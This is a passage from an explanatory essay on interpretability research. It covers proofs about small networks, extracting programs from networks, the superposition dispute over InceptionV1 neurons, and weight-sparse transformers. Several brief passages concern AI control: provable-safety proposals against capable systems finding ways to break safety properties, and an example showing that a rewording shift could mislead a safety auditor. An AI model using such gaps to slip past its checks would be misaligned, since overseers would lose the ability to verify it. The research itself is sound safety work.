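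Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with attention. Almost all of the variation in the networks' attention scores comes from one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. But the scores are the product of several matrices (tables of weights). When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices in full, but that takes more computation.

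Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, short proofs about large networks will be hard to find even when people understand the main mechanism. They suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about what typically happens. Such arguments would be less useful against someone who deliberately looks for the worst case.

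The networks that pick the largest number have only attention, but most transformers also contain layers of ordinary neurons. Nanda and colleagues had not explained how the neurons in their network combine sines and cosines. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out this step for networks that use the Pizza method. Let s be half the angle of the sum and t the angle of a candidate answer. Then, over a full turn of the angle φ,

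∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when the candidate is correct. An integral is the area under a curve, which many thin rectangles can approximate. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle.

In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the approximation was off by only 3% to 5%, but the best limit on the error they could prove without checking every input was 48% to 70%. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and they could not find a quick way to account for this, so the residue was a problem here too.

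The Pizza account was incomplete. Its formula explained 86% of the variation in the network's final scores, while the Clock formula explained 98%. The network used the Pizza method, but its neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which helped with numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle and made the scores look more like Clock's.

### Replacing networks with programs

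If people can extract a network's algorithm, they might not need to keep the network. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using neural networks to discover algorithms and then running those algorithms as ordinary programs. "The black box helps for learning, not for execution," they write. Networks help with learning because gradient descent can improve them little by little, while searching through all possible programs is much harder. But Tegmark and Omohundro argue that once training has found a good algorithm, conventional software should be able to run it just as efficiently.

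Under their plan, people would write a precise specification of what a program must and must not do. AI would write the program, along with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and secure hardware would run only programs with a valid proof. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One existing proof checker has only 300 lines of code.

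Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is the only way to guarantee control of very powerful AI. They reason that if a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable system may find it. But a proof can exist and still be too long to use. Checking every possible input of four small numbers took 140 trillion operations, and a language model accepts thousands of tokens. A program that replaced a language model would also have to contain everything the model knows, so the result might be a short program with an enormous table of facts.

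Writing the specification is another difficulty. A requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials is fairly easy to state formally. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with problems like this because it is much less clear how to specify that an AI must not drive humanity extinct. The Kalmykovs' plan for transparent automata had a similar problem because it needed axioms for subjects that have none.

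*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects earlier doubts about provable safety. One doubt, that nobody will be able to prove anything significant about an extremely complex system, is too sweeping. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, yet a short proof shows that 01010 never arises in it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects more convincingly that a proof about the real world depends on assumptions about physics that may be wrong.

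### Extracting programs automatically

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to turn networks into programs without human help. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a memory after each. Their system, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly and simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. It then checks whether the memory states form clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers. If they do, it lists how each state leads to the next, searches for short formulas that give the same results, and writes those formulas as Python code.

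In a network that adds binary numbers, the memory states formed four clusters, one for each combination of a digit to write and a digit to carry. The extracted program adds one column at a time, as people do on paper. It writes 1 if the two digits and the carry include an odd number of 1s, and carries 1 if they include at least two. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), it writes 0 and carries 1 in the right-hand column, does the same in the next, and then writes the final 1, which gives 100, or 4. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, including ones longer than those in the tests, though this step took manual work.

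MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had left out tasks that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so this success rate applies only to networks that had mastered their task. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. That comparison is long out of date, and Michaud and colleagues said even then that their benchmark could not show that MIPS was better than a language model.

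The method worked on only a narrow range of problems. It succeeded with binary addition but failed with addition in bases 3 to 7. It could extract a program for running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It failed on some networks because their memory states were too noisy to sort correctly, and on others because they stored information as continuous quantities, which do not fit into a list of separate states.

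A network can be successfully converted to code and still be hard to understand. One network added up the last five numbers in a list. Without the step that simplifies the weights, the extracted program was short, but it contained unexplained constants such as 198 and 483, and its structure was hard to follow. With that step, the program was also short and in the same language, but it was easy to understand because it stored the last five numbers and added them.

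### Proofs about larger networks

Gross et al. and Yip et al. had to design their proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid this manual work with a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model using one shared list of features. A general recipe could then turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The main experiments used a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories.

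The recipe works best if each neuron responds mainly to one feature at a time, because combinations add to the error that the proof has to allow for. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of a typical neuron's total input from features. Training the crosscoder to avoid combinations raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. The resulting guarantees were useful for single layers of neurons, but for the whole model the possible error was still too large to guarantee anything.

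Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied models with up to about two billion weights. Researchers often explain such models through replacement networks, which imitate part of the model using features that are easier to read. To test whether these features stay the same when a sentence is reworded, Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym and compared the twenty strongest features before and after. In the worst-affected layer of each model, only 27% to 70% of the features on either list were on both. In one example, a slight rewording of a request about growing a pathogen culture changed its features to ones about workplace culture, which could mislead a safety auditor.

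They then calculated a limit on how far a replacement network's output could differ from the original layer's for any input within a region around a sentence and its rewordings. These are the first formal guarantees of this kind for large language models, but they cover only one layer and one region at a time, while Gross and colleagues' proofs cover every possible input. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the replacements became less faithful in later layers. Direct searches for inputs on which the replacements did badly found the same trend, so the decline was not just a result of weak proofs.

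Training a replacement network with these limits in mind reduced the largest possible error by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the twenty strongest features would survive rewording. Part of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, because its next-word prediction changed after 21% of the single-synonym substitutions.

AI tools helped write the proofs in a form that a computer could check, as Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped. Combining the proofs for separate layers is still a problem. A proof about the whole model requires each layer's proof to cover everything the previous layer might produce, but for GPT-2's sixth layer the covered range was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff suggest that developers could retrain the model to make its layers easier to verify.

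## The neuron for cats and cars, and the dispute over superposition

Nanda and colleagues could explain their adding network partly because most of its neurons depended on a single circle. In larger networks, researchers have often found neurons that seem to have no single meaning. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier Google built in 2014. It responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

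In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues proposed studying networks neuron by neuron and connection by connection. They described "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*) and called such a neuron polysemantic, or having several meanings.

The example became famous because it conflicted with a simple picture of how classifiers might work. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* quotes a description of an ideal classifier, in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Researchers could then read the network's reasoning from its weights. If a neuron had large positive weights from a wheel neuron and a windscreen neuron, it would probably detect cars. A large weight from neuron 4e:55 is much harder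 to interpret, because it could pass on information about cats, cars or both. Most neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 looked at least as confusing.

*Zoom In* also included the original example of superposition, a circuit that seemed to show how such mixtures arise. A car detector in one layer connected strongly to several neurons in the next layer that appeared to detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was saving space by spreading its car signal over the dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover the signal from the combination.

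### How superposition would work

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in the activity of its neurons, and represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, which let a later layer measure one feature without interference from the rest. But many more directions fit if the network can tolerate a little interference.

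Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent five features. The network can space the features evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The table shows the activity each feature produces when present.

| Feature | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cat face | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Car front | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Boat | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Tree | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

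To detect a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the table's number for that neuron and feature, then adds the results. If the picture contains only a cat face, "cat face" scores 1, its neighbours "flower" and "car front" score 0.31, and the other two features score −0.81. The later layer can subtract 0.31 from every score and replace negative values with zero, which leaves only "cat face".

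This goes wrong when a flower and a car front appear together. Their activities add up to 0.19 and 0.59, which gives "flower" and "car front" scores of only 0.19 each, while "cat face" scores 0.62. After the subtraction, the only feature left is the cat face, which is not in the picture. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together.

Neuron 2 responds to both cat faces and car fronts because of where the network put them on the circle, and any other order of the five features would have worked just as well. Someone who studied this neuron alone wouldn't see that, and might look for something that cats and cars have in common. If real networks work like this, we can learn almost nothing about what a neuron is for from what it responds to.

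Layers with more neurons have far more room. Suppose each entry in a direction is 1/√n or −1/√n, chosen at random. To compare two directions, multiply them entry by entry and add the results. The total is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random directions the terms mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1/√n, or 0.03 for a thousand neurons. The probability that it is larger than some limit ε, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Among N directions there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is less than

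N² × e^(−nε²/2)

If this is no more than 1, some choice of N directions has no pairs over the limit. The condition holds for N up to e^(nε²/4). A thousand neurons and a limit of 0.2 therefore allow e¹⁰, or about 22,000, directions, all within 12 degrees of perpendicular to one another. Two thousand neurons allow about 485 million.

The interference still adds up when many features are present. In a layer of a thousand neurons, ten other random features would typically disturb a measurement by about 0.1, which is small compared with a signal of 1. A thousand would disturb it by about 1, enough to hide the signal. In this random arrangement every feature also involves every neuron, so studying the neurons one at a time would not reveal the features.

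### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to compress five numbers into two and then recover the five. Each number represented a feature, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, in perpendicular directions, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon, as in the table above.

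The experiment showed that gradient descent can produce superposition when features are rare and neurons are scarce. However, its features were unrelated random numbers, so the network had no similarities to use. A network trained on photographs can also save space by grouping things that resemble each other, and the toy models could not show whether it would do that or use superposition.

Attempts to label neurons in language models also went badly. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Many researchers gave up on single neurons and used sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features.

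### A shape that cats and cars share

In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread their most famous examples. He thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car both contain.

高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how the mistake could have happened. Researchers used to study a neuron by generating an image that activated it as strongly as possible. Because InceptionV1 had trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, these images tended to fill up with whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team adjusted the method so that the generated images had to activate the network in the way real photographs do, and they also looked at what suppressed the neuron. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the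 jets of water from a fireboat all activated neuron 4e:55, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

This is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it covers cases the old label did not predict and rules out others. It also fits a neuron halfway through a network, where later layers could use a V shape to help recognise many objects. People can usually find a common shape in two objects if they look hard enough, but the round objects make this one more convincing.

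The team reinterpreted the car circuit in a similar way. The supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, including many of the dogs in the training pictures and some cars. The superposition account required a later neuron to recover the hidden car signal from the combination, but Cammarata adds that none does. He never saw another circuit of this kind, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

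These corrections remove the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but the toy models still demonstrate that superposition can happen.

### Why the last layer looked tangled

Some of InceptionV1 remained unreadable even with better pictures of its neurons. Cammarata also blames its architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow. Engineers have since changed the design of image classifiers to help deep layers learn. When he trained a version with such improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds.

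If networks use superposition because they have too few neurons, shrinking a layer should produce it. According to 高, Cammarata reduced one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, but each covered more than a neuron in the original layer. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered most kinds of circle.

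This is a weaker test than it seems, because the toy models predict superposition in cramped networks only when features are rare. Networks with common features dropped the less important ones. Curves appear in almost every photograph, and detectors for different angles are easy to merge. A stronger test would shrink a layer whose features are rare and have little in common.

### Recursive generalization

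Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. He thinks a neuron grows during training like a tree, with new branches sprouting from existing ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, although the first and last have nothing obvious in common.

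In 高's example with pictures, a neuron that at first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers might come to respond to other yellow things and to round things, and eventually to broccoli.

In superposition, the network could have grouped its features in many other ways, so the grouping is uninformative, whereas in recursive generalization it has a history that people can follow. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, now that it is easier to watch neurons develop during training. Watching them matters because almost any two things can be linked by a long enough chain of associations, so someone who sees only the finished neuron could invent a plausible history for it even if its features had come together by chance.

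If a neuron responds to both rapeseed and broccoli, a reader who knows the history still needs other neurons to work out which one is present. This is less of a problem for a neuron that responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself", because its activity usually means much the same thing each time.

### What counts as a readable neuron

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units, called poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and his team did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

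The 90% figure depends on how one counts. Cammarata points out that a neuron looks less focused if one includes its weak activity. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which one could call a single subject or several. The same neuron also appeared to have unrelated functions because the labelling tool used only the preceding text, whereas the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata does not think a single score matters much, and included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

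The contrast with the 2023 figure of 1.7% is striking but hard to interpret, because the models, the tools and the standard for success have all changed. The two figures alone do not show how much each change contributed.

People can also find meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall that researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistical tests showed brain activity that seemed to track social emotions. They warn that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A readable label is good evidence only if the same procedure fails to produce one for an untrained network.

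### Testing the neurons of language models

Cammarata and four colleagues published more systematic tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks (the experts). AI agents described what each neuron responds to, and another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a vague description can be enough to rule out random text.

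A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be undone. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron for Colorado occasionally responds to tornadoes.

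Some neurons make more sense when researchers look at what they add to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

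Groups of neurons can also perform a task together. In Llama-3.1-8B, six neurons in six different layers make the model more likely to follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) measures their importance by how far the model's predictions shift when neurons are removed, with zero meaning no change. Removing the six gave a typical shift of 4.99. Removing all the other neurons in those layers, except four that are always active, gave a shift of only 0.053.

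Even so, single neurons may not account for everything a network represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders, which are replacement networks for single layers. Many features active in late layers closely matched single neurons. The rest varied more from one training run to the next, which suggests some of them were products of the method. But Shabalin and Piotrowski think the model uses some structure beyond single neurons, and they call for better ways to find it.

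### How many neurons one word needs

Interpreting a model would take less work if only a few neurons mattered at a time. When Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of the activity in their model's chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's average loss rose by only 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has far more neurons in total, the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the labels of the neurons the largest model needs for a single token.

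They also found that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched an expert that processes every token. With that expert's neurons counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%. These results show that the number of neurons to read grows with the size of the model, but they do not contradict the claim that most neurons are readable, which inneratom-ai had not yet tested.

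An average can also hide serious failures. If a model's loss is 2, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. That could be a tiny change for every token, or a rise of 5.8 for one token in a hundred, which would make the right word about 330 times less likely. The discarded activity might matter most in unusual situations, as Hendrycks and Hiscott feared for any summary of a network.

### The critics

The essay drew attention well beyond the people who study neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. The first part of this criticism is close to Cammarata's own description of the piece as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Later tests give the hunch some support. Cammarata co-wrote one of the studies with Tigges and colleagues, who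 work at the same company as he does, but Shone and Dunlap did theirs at Anthropic.

Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. He had already moved away from trying to understand whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on particular safety problems.

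Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. *Media Monitor* also reports that Cammarata acknowledged some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The figures of less than 0.01% and about 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Cammarata counts neurons whose activity people can describe. Hilton uses a much stricter standard for understanding, which he had set out nine months earlier.

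### From labels to an explanation

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of tiny networks for researchers to explain. Some read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. Hilton considers such a network explained only when someone can estimate how well it performs by reasoning from its weights, without trying examples. To count as fully understood, very little of its success can still look like luck. By this standard, the largest network his group more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

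They have put a lot of work into another network, with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They know approximately what five of its 16 neurons compute. One tracks the largest number so far while ignoring a particular position. Ignoring that position lowers the maximum only if it held the largest number, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number overall. Yet they cannot use this knowledge to explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time, rather than 80% or 100%. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate its accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by testing random inputs.

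Hilton's standard is stricter than many uses require. The doctors who worried about asthma needed to find one false pattern, which they could do without deriving the pneumonia model's accuracy. A readable neuron could similarly help a researcher learn why a language model made a particular mistake. But anyone who wants to rule out a whole class of mistakes needs to know how the neurons work together, which labels do not show.

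Philosophers' definition of a mechanism leads to the same conclusion, because it includes how the parts are organised. Labels for individual neurons describe when each one is active or what it contributes, but they do not explain how the neurons work together, just as sorting the microprocessor's transistors into types did not explain how the chip adds two numbers. If most neurons in a language model are readable, researchers have a much better list of parts than they expected, but they still have to trace how those parts produce an answer.

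Labels could also fail outside the texts that researchers used to write them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire's work, asks whether the descriptions still hold for gibberish, for malicious prompts, or for patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The most worrying behaviour of language models often appears in unfamiliar situations like these. The reply proposes that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. A neuron's label, such as "Colorado", could pass every test on ordinary text and still mislead someone trying to predict how the model would respond to a prompt unlike any it had seen.

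## Training a language model to have readable circuits

To explain how a language model's parts work together, a person has to follow the connections between them, and a neuron in an ordinary model has thousands. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reduced that number by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. A zero weight transmits nothing, so each neuron has only a few connections to follow.

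After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough to keep. This kind of training should discourage superposition, because spreading a concept over many neurons takes many weights.

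### Pruning a model to one circuit

A sparse model still contains circuits for everything it has learned about Python. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to isolate one ability at a time, each with one right and one wrong continuation. In one task, the model must decide whether a loop's first line continues with "in" or a colon, which depends on whether the line began with "for" or "while". In another, it must decide whether a program should open a file for reading or writing, based on the file's name.

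For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. It gives every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, one entry of an attention head's query, key or value, or a place where a layer reads or writes one entry of a token's vector. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer responds to the input. The program then adjusts the switches to minimise

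error on the task + k × number of nodes left on

where k sets the penalty on size, much as λ did for the length of a rule list in CORELS. An on-off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the program borrows the slope of a smooth curve. In most experiments, the circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a typical probability of about 86%.

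A circuit found this way is sufficient for the task, because it works with everything else frozen. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues froze only the circuit and left the rest of the model running, and performance collapsed. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiments had tested only whether single transistors were necessary.

The researchers also pruned an ordinary, dense model that predicted Python equally well. On average across the tasks, its circuits had about 16 times as many connections as the sparse model's.

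### How the model closes a string

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotes, as in `print('hello')` or `print("hello")`, but the closing quote must match the opening one. The sparse model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges (nonzero weights that connect two nodes). OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it in four steps:

1. The vector for the opening token has one entry that marks a single quote and another that marks a double quote.
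2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these entries. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a quote is present. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The head therefore finds the opening quote, ignores the text in between, and copies the quote's type to the last token.
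4. A positive copied value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative one makes a closing single quote more likely.

The third step works because attention weights grow exponentially with the score. As a made-up example, suppose the last token's query is 8, and the key is 1 at the opening quote and 0 at twenty other tokens. The scores are then 8 and 0, so the quote gets e⁸, or about 2,981, times as much attention as any other token, and over 99% of the total. If the opening quote is a double quote, with type +1, the head copies a value of about 0.99.

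The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses only 9, so some of these parts may do other things in other text. Gao and colleagues checked one of the circuit's nodes on ordinary code and found that it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked that example because it was clean, and say that not every node is as clean.

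### Counting brackets, and a mistake predicted in advance

Python lists start and end with square brackets. A simple list needs one closing bracket, but a list whose last item is also a list needs two. The model chooses between one and two using a crude measure of how deeply the list is nested. One attention head contains a detector for opening brackets and gives nearly equal attention to every token, so its output is the detector's average over all the text so far. This average serves as the measure of depth.

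A second head turns the measure into a yes-or-no answer. A "sink" absorbs the head's attention unless the average is high enough. When it is, the head produces a signal that makes the model write two closing brackets.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, so this method should fail in two opposite ways. The table shows both failures with invented numbers, assuming the model writes two brackets when the average is above 0.15.

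| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one | one |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one | two |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two | one |

Gao and colleagues found both failures. A comment containing unmatched brackets made the model close a simple list twice. On long nested lists, the model wrote too few brackets even with nothing frozen, and its errors closely tracked the fall in the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

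The circuit's failure on long lists is much better evidence for the explanation than its success on the original task, because the pruning program selected the circuit only for that success. A general weakness on long inputs would not explain why stray brackets cause the opposite mistake. Dense models also fail, but this is weaker evidence about how they work, since different mechanisms can make the same mistake. Even so, studying the readable model revealed a weakness in models that nobody had analysed.

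The explanation is a simplification. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two others to compensate. They also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections to the rest of the model. They were "reasonably confident" about the three steps for lists like those in the task.

The researchers interpreted only one other circuit by hand. It tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. Where the program defines the variable, one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that token and retrieve the type. Each of the three circuits took about a day's work, and the researchers had chosen these tasks because they looked simple.

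### Circuits that the model does not use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the approach with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks. On a third, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models showed no advantage. But pruning could produce circuits that did not match what the model was doing.

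Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task, in which the right word after a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods" was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The model had never learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning also changed the role of some nodes. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

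Another task used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. In the pruning examples, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it did not rely on this shortcut. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were almost never right on those sentences.

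Drori froze nodes at zero, and later thought that freezing them at their averages might have given more faithful circuits. But with averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which does not settle whether sparse training is a good idea.

Gao and colleagues' 16-fold difference is more vulnerable to this criticism than the failure on long lists, because it compares the sizes of circuits that pruning produced. The failure happened in the full model, so a misleading circuit could not have caused it. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness, such as swapping values that the explanation treats as equivalent and checking that the behaviour stays the same.

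A reply to Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to freeze and which to leave running. A circuit would then pass only if it worked for every choice, so it could not depend on a particular combination of frozen nodes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses adversarial training to split an ordinary language model's weights into components, and includes a study of how the model closes brackets.

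### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task that researchers have chosen. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead started from a single weight and asked when it matters, in any text the model might be given. They removed the weight, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places.

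A description of where a weight matters can be tested by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only where the description applies. If the description is good, this should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else instead should recover no more than 25%. The description may cover at most half the text. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model passed perfectly with the description "the current word is import or from".

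On text that the describing model had not seen, this worked reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% of those in Drori's sparse model. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but not the ranking of the four models. Part of the gap may exist because removing a single weight from a dense model usually has too small an effect to measure reliably.

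Looking at weights can also refine a neuron's label. A neuron in the code model appeared to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the descriptions showed that different weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits.

These descriptions state when a weight matters, but not what it computes. They also cover only a few neighbouring tokens, so they cannot express a condition such as being inside an unfinished string. Some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that these descriptions cannot capture.

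### What readability costs

When Gao and colleagues made a model sparser without changing its total number of weights, its circuits became smaller but it predicted Python less well. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both circuit size and prediction, so the trade-off is less severe in larger models. However, they could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, still describes keeping larger models readable as a challenge.

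The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability, whereas readable models for tabular data usually give up only a little accuracy. The sparse models need more computing mainly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its specialised matrix units, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips would need extra space for the wiring, so models of this kind will probably never match the best dense ones.

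In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a new model "a terrible cost" of the method, but he accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

The tasks are also very simple. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum announcement of the paper (2025), pointed out that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people will need AI to understand them. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", as Lillicrap and Kording suspected was the case for Go.

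### Starting from a trained model

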